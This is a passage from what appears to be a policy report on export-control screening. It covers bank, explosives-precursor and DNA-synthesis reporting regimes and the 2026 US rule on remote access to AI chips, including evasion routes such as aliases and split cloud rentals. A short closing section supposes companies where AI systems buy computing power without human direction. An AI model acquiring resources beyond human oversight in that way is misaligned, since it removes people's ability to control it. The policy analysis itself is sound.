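| One careless maker, no sharing | 97% |
| The four careful makers improve from 72% to 90% | 93% |
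| The four careful makers share refusals, but the careless one doesn't join | 93% |
| The careless maker improves to 72%, no sharing | 81% |
| All five share refusals | 40% |

Careful makers achieve little by screening better or by sharing information only with each other. The gain is much larger when the careless maker joins the sharing, because it can then rely on the others' judgement. But careless firms are the least likely to join voluntarily.

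Recognising the buyer is difficult in practice. Salisbury mentions a US indictment that listed 13 company names and eight personal aliases for Li Fang Wei, a Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme. If half of refused buyers came back under identities that nobody recognised, the 40 per cent in the last row would rise to about 69 per cent. Shared records therefore need to include the exact specification as well as the name. Trainer and Finlay describe a competition entry that would link seemingly unrelated buyers who ask for delivery to the same area. It could also reveal a buyer who gets half the parts for a weapon through one company and the rest through another.

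### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy addresses all of these failures.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalties | A sale is worth more than the risk | Sellers who cannot see the real buyer |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Managers or insiders hide what they know | Orders that nobody at the company finds suspicious |
| Legal protection for reports | Fear of exposing past sales | Small firms without the time or skill to check |
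| Shared databases | Refused buyers try other sellers | Insiders who help the buyer |

**Heavier penalties.** If a seller makes a profit of *g* on each dollar of an illegal sale and would pay a penalty of *k* dollars if caught, the sale is financially worthwhile unless the chance of being caught exceeds *g*/*k*. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments. At that rate, a seller with a 20 per cent profit margin would be deterred only if it expected at least a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Doubling the penalty would lower this threshold to 5 per cent, but investigators see unlisted goods so rarely that the real chance may be lower still. The calculation leaves out prison and lost export privileges, which frighten executives more than fines do. The more serious objection is that heavier penalties also discourage disclosure, because a company that has just discovered a bad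 past sale has more to lose by reporting the buyer.

Whistleblower rewards could encourage employees to report what a manager wants to hide. In a scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro, warehouse staff might know more than the compliance team. However, a reward set as a share of the penalty pays nothing when the seller refuses the order, because there is no penalty. It would also give employees a reason to wait while the illegal sales, and their eventual reward, grew. A fixed payment for useful information about refused buyers would avoid both problems, but BIS agents, who already have too many cases, would have to sort through many more weak tips.

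**Legal protection for reports.** A law could bar prosecutors from using a company's report against it. Protection limited to the enquiry being reported would do little for a pump maker worried about ten pumps it sold to the same customer last year. But if the law also covered past sales, a company that had knowingly supplied a weapons programme could escape punishment by reporting its customer. A compromise would protect past sales made in good faith, but the company would still have to trust investigators to agree that it had acted in good faith.

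**Shared databases.** A database of refused buyers would contain many honest ones. If the manufacturer in the earlier example refused all 27 orders left after its inquiries and entered the buyers, about 20 of them would be innocent. One cautious refusal could then shut a new company out of a whole market, perhaps without the company ever learning why. The database could delete old entries and let buyers contest them, but a front company could contest its entry to find out what had made the seller suspicious. Sellers could also respond to a match by asking questions instead of refusing the order. That would be fairer to honest buyers, but some front companies would give convincing answers, so the chance of stopping them would be lower than the table suggests.

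## Reporting by banks, chemical sellers and DNA makers

American banks must report suspicious payments, and the law protects them from lawsuits for doing so. European sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives must report suspicious orders within 24 hours, even orders they refuse. Companies that make DNA to order have mostly checked their customers under voluntary guidance. US export control has no equivalent of the banks' protection or the chemical sellers' deadline. Banks now file 4.8 million reports a year, but only a small share appear to lead to an investigation.

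### What a bank must report

If the coffee company pays for its pumps through an American bank, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules.

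The bank must also report a payment that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that this customer would not normally make, if it can find no reasonable explanation. This is the most useful ground for catching weapons buyers, because the bank doesn't have to work out what crime the customer may be committing. The bank must report attempted payments too, even if it turns the coffee company away. A pump maker that turns away a suspicious customer usually has no duty to report the attempted purchase.

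The bank has 30 days to report after first noticing the facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In urgent cases it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It must keep supporting documents, such as original invoices, for five years and give them to investigators on request.

A customer cannot hold a bank liable for making a report or for not telling the customer about it. This protection covers both voluntary and compulsory reports. It does not excuse the bank's own offences, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties that year. A similar rule for exporters would therefore address their fear of being sued by an honest customer, but not their fear that a report will lead investigators to an earlier illegal sale.

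Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal it exists. If a court subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN. The bank can still share the underlying facts with another financial institution to prepare a joint report.

A bank that reports a payment does not have to stop it. BuzzFeed News reported in 2020 that banks could keep processing, and profiting from, transactions they had flagged. An exporter could not safely do the same with goods such as pumps, because filing a report would not bring them back once they had shipped.

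### How many bank reports are used

Banks and other financial institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. The best evidence of what the reports achieve comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In 2025, 11.7 per cent of their new investigations began with a filing from a bank or other business. Of those investigations, 89.3 per cent began with a suspicious activity report, or about 10 per cent of all new investigations.

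Reports are useful much more often in cases that have already begun. In 88.6 per cent of the IRS cases opened that year, at least one filing concerned the main suspect.

Nicholas Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues that this record does not justify compulsory reporting. He works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that wants investigators to get warrants for bank records. He estimates from earlier years' figures that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations in 2025. On that estimate, about 308 investigations began with filings of any kind, including about 275 that began with suspicious activity reports. The smaller number is roughly one IRS investigation for every 17,500 suspicious activity reports, though Anthony applies it to all filings.

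The ratio understates the reports' value because other agencies use them too. FinCEN counts 5,957 people the FBI arrested in 2025 as "tied to" bank filings, but does not say how many of those cases began with a filing. In its survey of people who search the database, 86 per cent said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

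The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that about 4 per cent of more than 640,000 reports filed in 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The figure is old, and the institute's members would like to file fewer reports, but there is no good official figure to compare it with. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports, so FinCEN cannot give banks full feedback.

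Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only 5.4 per cent of the 167 million cash reports filed over ten years. Some officials told the auditors that they started investigations more often from suspicious activity reports than from cash reports. Requiring exporters to report every sale above a certain value would probably also produce many reports that go unread.

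### What banks notice about exports

Until 2022, banks had no standard way to mark a report about export evasion. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a speech reproduced by the trade newsletter WTTL that its analysts had to search through every report to find the relevant ones. BIS and FinCEN then created a code for suspected Russian evasion. They later added a second code, listed by BIS as "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", for the rest of the world.

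FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* analyses the first 333 reports with the Russian code, filed between June 2022 and July 2023. These reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. Banks often could not tell exactly what their customers were exporting. They relied on what they knew of their customers' businesses, and sometimes on invoices or shipping documents.

Banks can, however, see a change of payer. One American maker of parts for moving fluids received payments from Russia until October 2022, and then from a company in Central Asia. The manufacturer might have treated the company as a new customer, but its bank could see that the new payments had replaced the Russian ones. In other cases, Central Asian companies with Russian parents or affiliates bought from suppliers that had previously dealt with those Russian firms.

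The bank would be less likely than the pump maker to notice that a coffee company had ordered pumps for uranium hexafluoride. Their reports would therefore complement each other, particularly if both named the intermediary trading company.

BIS has published two figures on how useful the coded reports are. In May 2023, Axelrod said one in three had been "directly useful and actioned" (Export Compliance Daily, *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says*, 2023). By December 2024, BIS analysts had reviewed more than 1,400 reports and acted on more than 160, or about 11 per cent. Axelrod counted a report as acted on if it gave agents a new lead, advanced an existing case or helped put a company on the Entity List (*Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, 2024). He did not say how many of the 160 were new leads.

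The later reports seem to have been much less useful. If one in three of the first 333 led to action, they account for about 111 of the 160. Only about 50 of the next 1,070 or so, or 5 per cent, then led to action. Banks may have reported the most obvious cases first, or begun using the code for weaker suspicions. BIS may also have been stricter about what it counted in 2024. Even so, 5 per cent is a reasonable rate for a small team that can find the reports by searching for a code.

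### Explosives precursors in the EU

Some chemicals used in cleaning, farming and industry can also be made into bombs. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) calls them explosives precursors and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions involving them. A transaction is suspicious if, considering all relevant factors, there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally.

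The seller may refuse the order but must report it either way, within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious. According to a European Parliament summary, online marketplaces have the same duty. An earlier law, *Regulation (EU) No 98/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), required a report only "without undue delay". A fixed deadline is easier to enforce, and it matters more for a chemical that a customer can carry home than for a machine that takes months to build.

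Each member state must run a contact point that takes reports at any hour, by telephone, e-mail, web form or another effective method. The European Commission publishes a list of these contact points, so a shop, unlike an American exporter, does not have to choose between agencies. *Precursors to explosives*, from Luxembourg's national protection office (HCPN), says that sellers must also train employees to spot suspicious transactions, check sales to professional customers and make sure that no stock is missing. Sellers must report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours.

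The EU does not appear to publish a yearly total of these reports or say how many prove useful. The evidence that these reports can work comes from individual cases.

In February 2011 Carolina Biological Supply, an American company, told the FBI about a suspicious chemical order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. A freight company separately alerted the local police to the delivery, which gave the authorities a second reason to investigate him. The FBI arrested Aldawsari later that month, and in 2012 a court sentenced him to life in prison for attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction.

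Before Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people on 22 July 2011, Norwegian customs officers had given the security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical dealer. Breivik's name was on the list, but the service did not follow it up before the attacks. His purchase was small and the list had several dozen names, so he is much easier to pick out in hindsight. This warning came from customs rather than the seller, but a seller's tip can be lost in the same way if nobody has time to investigate it.

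### DNA synthesis

Laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer supplies. A careful provider establishes who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. It also compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and asks an expert to review any close match.

The sequence check has an advantage over most export screening because it examines the product itself. A customer can invent a research project, but the provider still needs the actual sequence to make the DNA. The nearest equivalent for a pump maker is a specification that only an enrichment plant would need. Vaccine researchers also need DNA from dangerous viruses, so a match does not prove bad intent, and the provider has to use the customer check to decide whether the order is legitimate.

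In voluntary guidance issued in 2023, the US health department asked DNA providers to screen both customers and sequences, and to contact the FBI if they cannot resolve concerns about an order. In 2024 the White House added a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

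Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. The American revision and the European proposal were both unfinished at the end of 2025, so providers should check for later changes.

The American framework put pressure on providers through their customers, much as Salisbury wanted large aerospace companies to demand export checks from their suppliers. A provider that did not screen would have lost its federally funded customers but could still have sold to everyone else, including buyers avoiding checks.

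Voluntary screening did badly in the best-known test. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 providers had filled their orders for DNA fragments from the 1918 influenza virus, in a test arranged with the FBI. The result shows that a company's promise to screen is weak evidence that it will catch a dangerous order. However, supplying the fragments was not necessarily illegal, and the test did not measure how often providers report the orders they refuse. Exporters could be tested the same way, with invented orders from convincing front companies.

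### What export control lacks

The table compares the three systems with US export control.

| System | Is reporting compulsory? | Who receives the report? | Is the seller protected? | What share proves useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Yes, usually within 30 days, including attempted payments | FinCEN | Yes, from liability to customers and others | About 4% led to follow-up in 2017; about 11% of export-coded reports led to action by BIS |
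| EU explosives precursors | Yes, within 24 hours, including refused orders | A national contact point | The reporting article contains no immunity | No EU-wide figure found |
| DNA synthesis under US guidance | No | The FBI | The guidance gives no immunity | No public figure found |
| US export control | Generally no, except under sanctions and arms rules | BIS, HSI or the FBI | No general immunity, but possible credit in a later penalty case | No public figure found |

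Protection from lawsuits would be the easiest part of the bank reporting system to extend to exporters. A pump maker that reports an honest coffee company could be sued for the coffee company's lost business or damaged reputation. Banks are protected even when they report voluntarily, so Congress could protect exporters in the same way without requiring them to report.

A ban on telling the customer about a report would also help by deterring salespeople from warning buyers. But honest buyers could not correct a mistake in a report they didn't know about. This harm is more tolerable if the report only prompts an investigation than if other sellers use it to refuse orders.

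Banks also have legal permission to share suspicions with one another. Exporters would need similar permission to share a database of refused buyers. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to share suspicions, but FinCEN found that only about 1,690 mentioned doing so in 2025, in about 65,480 reports (1.4 per cent of the total). Legal permission alone evidently does not make sharing routine, although some sharing may go unmentioned in reports.

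Investigators can also question banks. In 2025 they sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies through FinCEN and received 64,259 positive responses. BIS does something similar on a smaller scale with its Project Guardian letters, which go only to selected companies. Under a broader system, investigators could ask every vacuum pump maker whether a particular trading company had contacted it.

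Compulsory reporting is harder to copy because BIS could not handle many more reports. In the earlier hypothetical example, a manufacturer with 50,000 orders flagged about 1,008 and still had doubts about 27 after making inquiries. If the same rates applied to the 32 million dual-use exports of 2021, reporting every flag would produce about 645,000 reports, or 3,400 for each BIS agent and analyst. Reporting only the unresolved cases would produce about 17,000, or 91 each. The real rates would vary greatly between products, but sellers should have to report a red flag only if their inquiry fails to resolve it.

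Penalties for failing to report would also increase the number of reports. A bank risks punishment for missing a suspicious payment but seldom for filing a useless report, so it has good reason to report when in doubt. Exporters would do the same under a similar rule.

The EU limits the number of reports by requiring them only for particular chemicals. Export authorities could likewise require reports for a short list of products that weapons programmes need, such as corrosion-resistant pumps and high-speed switches. Buyers could still order something just outside the list. But filing a report burdens an honest seller much less than waiting two months for a licence, so the list could include many pumps below the licensing threshold.

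## Customer checks by sellers of AI chips and cloud computing

A company can use AI chips without possessing them by opening an account with a data centre and accessing them over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, anyone exporting advanced AI chips has therefore had to consider who will use them remotely as well as who will own them. The operator of an overseas data centre may also need a US licence before it takes on a large Chinese tenant. Neither the exporter nor the operator has a general duty to report a customer it turns away.

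### What changes when the customer rents

Suppose a data-centre operator in Norway orders 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, built into servers. The server maker can check the operator much as the pump maker checks the coffee company. An H100 server holds eight chips and draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the site needs roughly 2.5 megawatts to run the servers, plus power for cooling.

The server maker learns little from these checks about the operator's tenants, who will use the chips. Some tenants may not have signed up when the servers ship. Others may leave after six months, and new tenants can replace them without anybody moving a server.

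Many of the usual red flags also don't apply to cloud tenants, who have no freight forwarder, shipping route or packaging, and no reason to decline installation. The closest equivalent to a delivery address is a tenant's login location, which the tenant can disguise by routing its connection through another country.

But the operator has one large advantage over the pump maker because it deals with the tenant continuously. It can see each month how much computing power the tenant uses, and it can cut the tenant off within minutes. A pump maker that learns the truth after delivery can refuse to supply spare parts, but it can't take back the pumps.

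### Earlier attempts to check these customers

For years, US export rules hardly restricted renting computing power. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

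In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that cloud providers should vet the customers who rent the most computing power, as banks vet account holders. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and other colleagues added that providers could keep records and verify some of their customers' claims, often without reading the customers' data. Neither paper tested how many suspicious customers such checks would catch.

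The Commerce Department had proposed something similar in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers, collecting names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, whether or not the provider suspected anything.

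The proposal's identity checks were based on an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2021. Its training reports were based on an order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The department does not appear to have finalized either part.

Foundries may not know whether a customer's chip is meant for an AI data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, therefore required foundries and the companies that package chips to treat certain advanced chips as controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. One way to do so was to have a trusted packager confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

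The presumption shifts the risk of not knowing onto the foundry. A foundry that knows nothing about an unfamiliar designer's chip has to assume the chip needs a licence, while a pump maker that sees no red flags can accept the coffee company's account.

In May 2025 BIS published guidance for companies that sell advanced chips. It suggested checking when a new customer was founded, because a firm created after the first broad chip controls of October 2022 may exist to get around them. Other suggested checks were where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and whether a data centre has the power, cooling and space for what it has ordered. BIS considered it a red flag if a cloud provider did not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. It also warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese weapons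 or military-intelligence work. The rules still did not cover renting computing power for ordinary commercial purposes.

Under red flag 28 on BIS's list, a provider that helped a foreign customer train a controlled AI model had to ask whether the customer intended to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to apply. The flag has not applied to any model since BIS removed the control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

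Checks on remote users became a condition of some chip sales in January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case rather than presume it would refuse them. Exporters must identify their customers' remote end users in certain countries of concern (Mayer Brown, 2026). The rule in the Federal Register also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its users to keep prohibited parties from logging in.

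By then, sellers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in a "D:5" country, one on the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes the guidance in which BIS confirmed this. For example, a seller needs a licence to send the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway, just as it would to send them to the parent in Shenzhen. However, the subsidiary could still rent chips from a Norwegian company, and the US government issued the November rule to stop that.

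### The November 2026 rule

Under the new § 744.24, BIS requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the person doing so has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will give a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau access to a significant volume of computing power. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

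Knowledge has its usual broad meaning here. If the Norwegian operator has announced that a Shenzhen company's subsidiary will be its main tenant, the server maker cannot ship and later claim that it was never certain.

Under BIS's new rule, the duty to investigate is wider than usual. To comply, data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the countries concerned, even if nothing about the order seems odd.

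Ownership and headquarters are different tests, and a provider can easily confuse them. If a Chinese investor owns 40 per cent of a tenant that has its headquarters in Oslo and no parent company, that stake does not by itself mean the tenant is headquartered in China. It is a reason to find out who really runs the company, and the provider should record the answer.

**Changes of use.** The Norwegian operator may have only European tenants when the chips arrive. If one leaves a year later and a company with a Chinese parent wants to take over 800 chips, the operator needs a licence before it agrees. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The operator has to do the check because the server maker may never hear about the new tenant.

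A data centre that was already giving such customers significant computing power before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". The threat is effective because data centres regularly need new chips, and the best ones are American.

**Foreign equipment.** US export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but § 744.24 has no such exemption. A server built in Taiwan around a covered chip is still controlled, even if the chip accounts for little of the server's value.

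BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because it judged that they don't pose the same threat. The exemption covers, for example, a Chinese online shop that needs a great deal of computing power to recommend products. However, the same chips could train a language model at other times. The exemption depends on what the tenant runs, which is harder for the operator to check than the tenant's name.

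The rule's licence requirement for the five added countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) applies regardless of remote use. Customers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt only if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls.

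BIS narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the January 2025 presumption. Chip designers in places that need a licence for AI chips now have fewer routes, so a foundry has to check where the designer and its ultimate parent are based to know which routes remain.

BIS calls all these products "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips. An executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government documents. The new name does not limit the rule to some future, more powerful kind of AI.

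| Seller | Its customer | What it has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry or packager | Chip designer | Where the designer and its ultimate parent are based, and whether the chip is a controlled one |
| Chip or server maker | Data-centre operator | Who owns the operator, whether the site can run the chips, and whether large tenants will be Chinese-headquartered |
| Data-centre operator or cloud provider | Tenant or reseller | Where the tenant's ultimate parent is based, how much computing power it will use, and whether the recommender exemption applies |

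### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

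989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Using 8-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip then works twice as fast. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed, so its figure is the same. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 36,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Servers of eight chips |
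|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 |
| A chip at the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case sales to China | 21,000 | 572 | 72 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

These are small clusters by the industry's standards. Datasection, a Japanese provider that has a deal with the Chinese company Tencent, announced a cluster of 10,000 B300 chips in Sydney in December 2025, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The B300 is at least as fast as the B200, so that cluster is at least 30 times the threshold. As chips get faster, clusters with fewer and fewer chips will reach the threshold unless BIS raises it.

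The threshold applies to the computing power that the covered customers can use, so the Norwegian operator's 2,000 H100s do not trigger it if those customers rent only 500. BIS's explanation is less clear about whether to combine the computing power of several such customers, because it refers to "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in others. If ten tenants with Chinese parents each rent 100 H100s, none comes close to the threshold alone, but together they use 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of counting computing power toward it important subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

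An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a tenant's computing power between two of its sites if they are "linked data centres", meaning they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A tenant with 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Sweden has about 6.3 million TPP at each site and 12.6 million in total, so the operator needs a licence if the sites are linked.

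The tenant could instead rent 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies. Each company would see a customer at about half the threshold, and neither would know about the other rental. Training one large model across two distant sites is harder than training it in one building, but the tenant could easily run finished models that way or train two smaller ones.

TPP also measures speed, but the amount of computing a customer does depends on time as well. A tenant that uses 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold but does about 320 times as much computing as one that exceeds it by using 800 for a single day. An operator that wants to spot a serious training project should therefore look at both how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

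### What a cloud provider can see

A tenant large enough to reach the threshold can hardly be anonymous. At an invented but plausible price of $3 an hour per H100, renting 760 of them costs about $20 million a year. For a deal that size, the provider's staff will negotiate a contract, check the tenant's credit and probably speak to its engineers, and they can ask who owns the company at any of these stages.

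Payment records can reveal more about a tenant than its account name. If a Shenzhen company pays the bills of a tenant registered in Oslo, that company is probably the tenant's parent. The provider can also compare the tenant's funds with its business. A firm with six employees and no products has no obvious source for $20 million, though an honest start-up with rich investors may look much the same.

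The provider's technical records show the number and type of chips, the hours they run, the amount of data going in and out, and the internet addresses from which people log in. They also give some idea of what the chips are used for. Training a large model usually keeps hundreds of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a service that answers users' questions tends to be busier during the day than at night. If a recommender system showed the training pattern for three months, the provider would have reason to ask about it, although such systems need training too.

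None of this shows what the tenant is training a model to do. The tenant may encrypt its data, and its contract may forbid the provider to look at what is stored or running on the machines. If the tenant rents whole servers and installs its own software, the provider may see little more than power and network readings. Honest tenants insist on these limits because their models and customer records are valuable, and because privacy law may require them to protect the records. A provider that inspected every tenant's work would lose honest customers.

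The licence requirement under § 744.24 depends on where the customer is based and how much computing power it gets. The provider can find most of this in identity documents, company registers and its own billing system, so for most purposes it doesn't need to inspect what the customer is running. This was a sensible choice because providers could not have reliably applied a test based on the model's purpose, even though such a test would have been closer to the real danger.

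Resellers are a bigger problem than encryption. Introl reports that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on Amazon cloud servers with restricted Nvidia chips through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. In such an arrangement, Amazon's direct customer is the intermediary. At $3 an hour, the money would have rented one H100 continuously for a little over a year, so the purchase was far too small to reach the new threshold. But a reseller's 50 or 100 such clients could together use a significant volume while the provider sees a single account.

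The rule also covers "indirect" access, to deal with resellers. The provider can require a reseller to identify its larger clients and their parents, and to impose the same condition on any reseller below it. Resellers have a legitimate reason to resist, since a provider that knows who their clients are could sell to those clients directly. An independent auditor could check the client list without giving it to the provider's sales staff.

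### Whether anyone must report a suspicious tenant

If the Norwegian operator concludes that a prospective tenant is hiding a Chinese parent, it can refuse the business without telling BIS. Section 744.24 requires the operator to investigate and, where necessary, apply for a licence, but it does not change the general US position that reporting refused buyers is voluntary. The operator must disclose the tenant only if it wants to go ahead and applies for a licence.

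The reports that exporters file for US-headquartered customers in the five added countries cover sales they consider lawful. An analyst might find a suspicious pattern in these reports, such as a small American company whose Malaysian subsidiary keeps buying servers, but exporters have no duty to point it out.

Like a refused pump buyer, a tenant refused by one provider can try another, and it can do so more easily because there are no goods to ship. If the tenant learns from the refusal that the provider counts linked sites together, it can split its next request among separate companies. Only someone who received reports from several providers could see that pattern.

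The abandoned part of the 2024 proposal would have given the government some of this information. It would have required reports on foreign customers who trained powerful models, including honest customers, so officials would have had many uninteresting reports to read. A narrower rule could require a report only when a provider refuses a customer near the threshold because the customer will not identify its parent company. Few customers rent 700 chips, so BIS could read every report.

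### The dispute over the rule

Critics' main legal complaint, as Gear Live puts it, is that BIS regulates the movement of goods and a remote login is not a shipment. BIS largely avoided this objection by attaching the licence to the chips. A server maker that sends new chips to Norway is plainly exporting them, and BIS has long restricted exports based on their end use.

The objection is stronger for chips already in place. If the Norwegian operator replaces a European tenant with a Chinese one, nothing physical moves. BIS can reply that its regulations already treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. A court might still question whether an operator transfers a chip by letting someone log in to it, particularly after BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. For the same reason, Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier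 deployments contestable, and operators who relied on the old opinions have a fair complaint if BIS now treats them as offenders.

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS express authority over remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 13 January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on its version by the summer. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* in November that this bill or a similar one would probably go forward.

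Companies have also objected, with some reason, to the speed and manner of the change. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS imposed the rule without the usual notice and comment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS will have to answer operators' questions about linked sites and multiple tenants. The case for speed is that a long consultation would have given Chinese companies months to sign contracts and fill data centres before the rule took effect.

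The effects on business appear large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. The authors' firm, the chip research company SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That total will include business the government wanted to stop, but it may also include honest Malaysian or Brazilian projects waiting for a licence, and it does not separate the two.

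Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests. This could happen if operators who value Chinese tenants buy Chinese chips instead. Those operators would then be outside the reach of US rules, and the United States would lose both the sale and the record of who was using the machines. This is more likely if Chinese chips become better and more plentiful.

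The rule's defenders argue that stopping a company from buying 1,000 chips makes little sense if it can still rent them across a border. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that the Remote Access Security Act would put cloud computing under export control "just like physical chips". BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones. The defenders are right on this point, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips its developer owns.

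Renting differs from selling in that an operator can stop a tenant's access and keep a record of what it used, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. This supports granting some licences on condition that the operator monitors the tenant and reports changes, which the case-by-case review allows. It also makes the government's recent choices look inconsistent. In January 2026 the government opened a path for selling H200s to China, where it has little control over them, while Congress was considering limits on renting chips elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* said that these developments sent mixed signals.

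Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Chips that stay in the country are never exported, so § 744.24 does not apply to them, although other rules still forbid Americans to support weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence. This creates another inconsistency, because a Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 800 H100s in Norway may be able to rent them in Virginia without one. The identity checks proposed in January 2024 would have covered such customers.

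## Could sellers notice a buyer run by AI

Sellers would probably fail to notice most companies in which AI systems handle purchasing without human direction. Such a company can place sensible orders, answer questions and pay its bills. Most export red flags are signs that a buyer is hiding something, and this kind of buyer may have nothing to hide. A seller that became suspicious would have no obvious agency to tell, because export rules do not treat a lack of human direction as a problem in itself. Providers of computing power have the best chance of noticing, if they periodically check that a person can explain and stop the purchases.

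### What counts as an AI-run buyer

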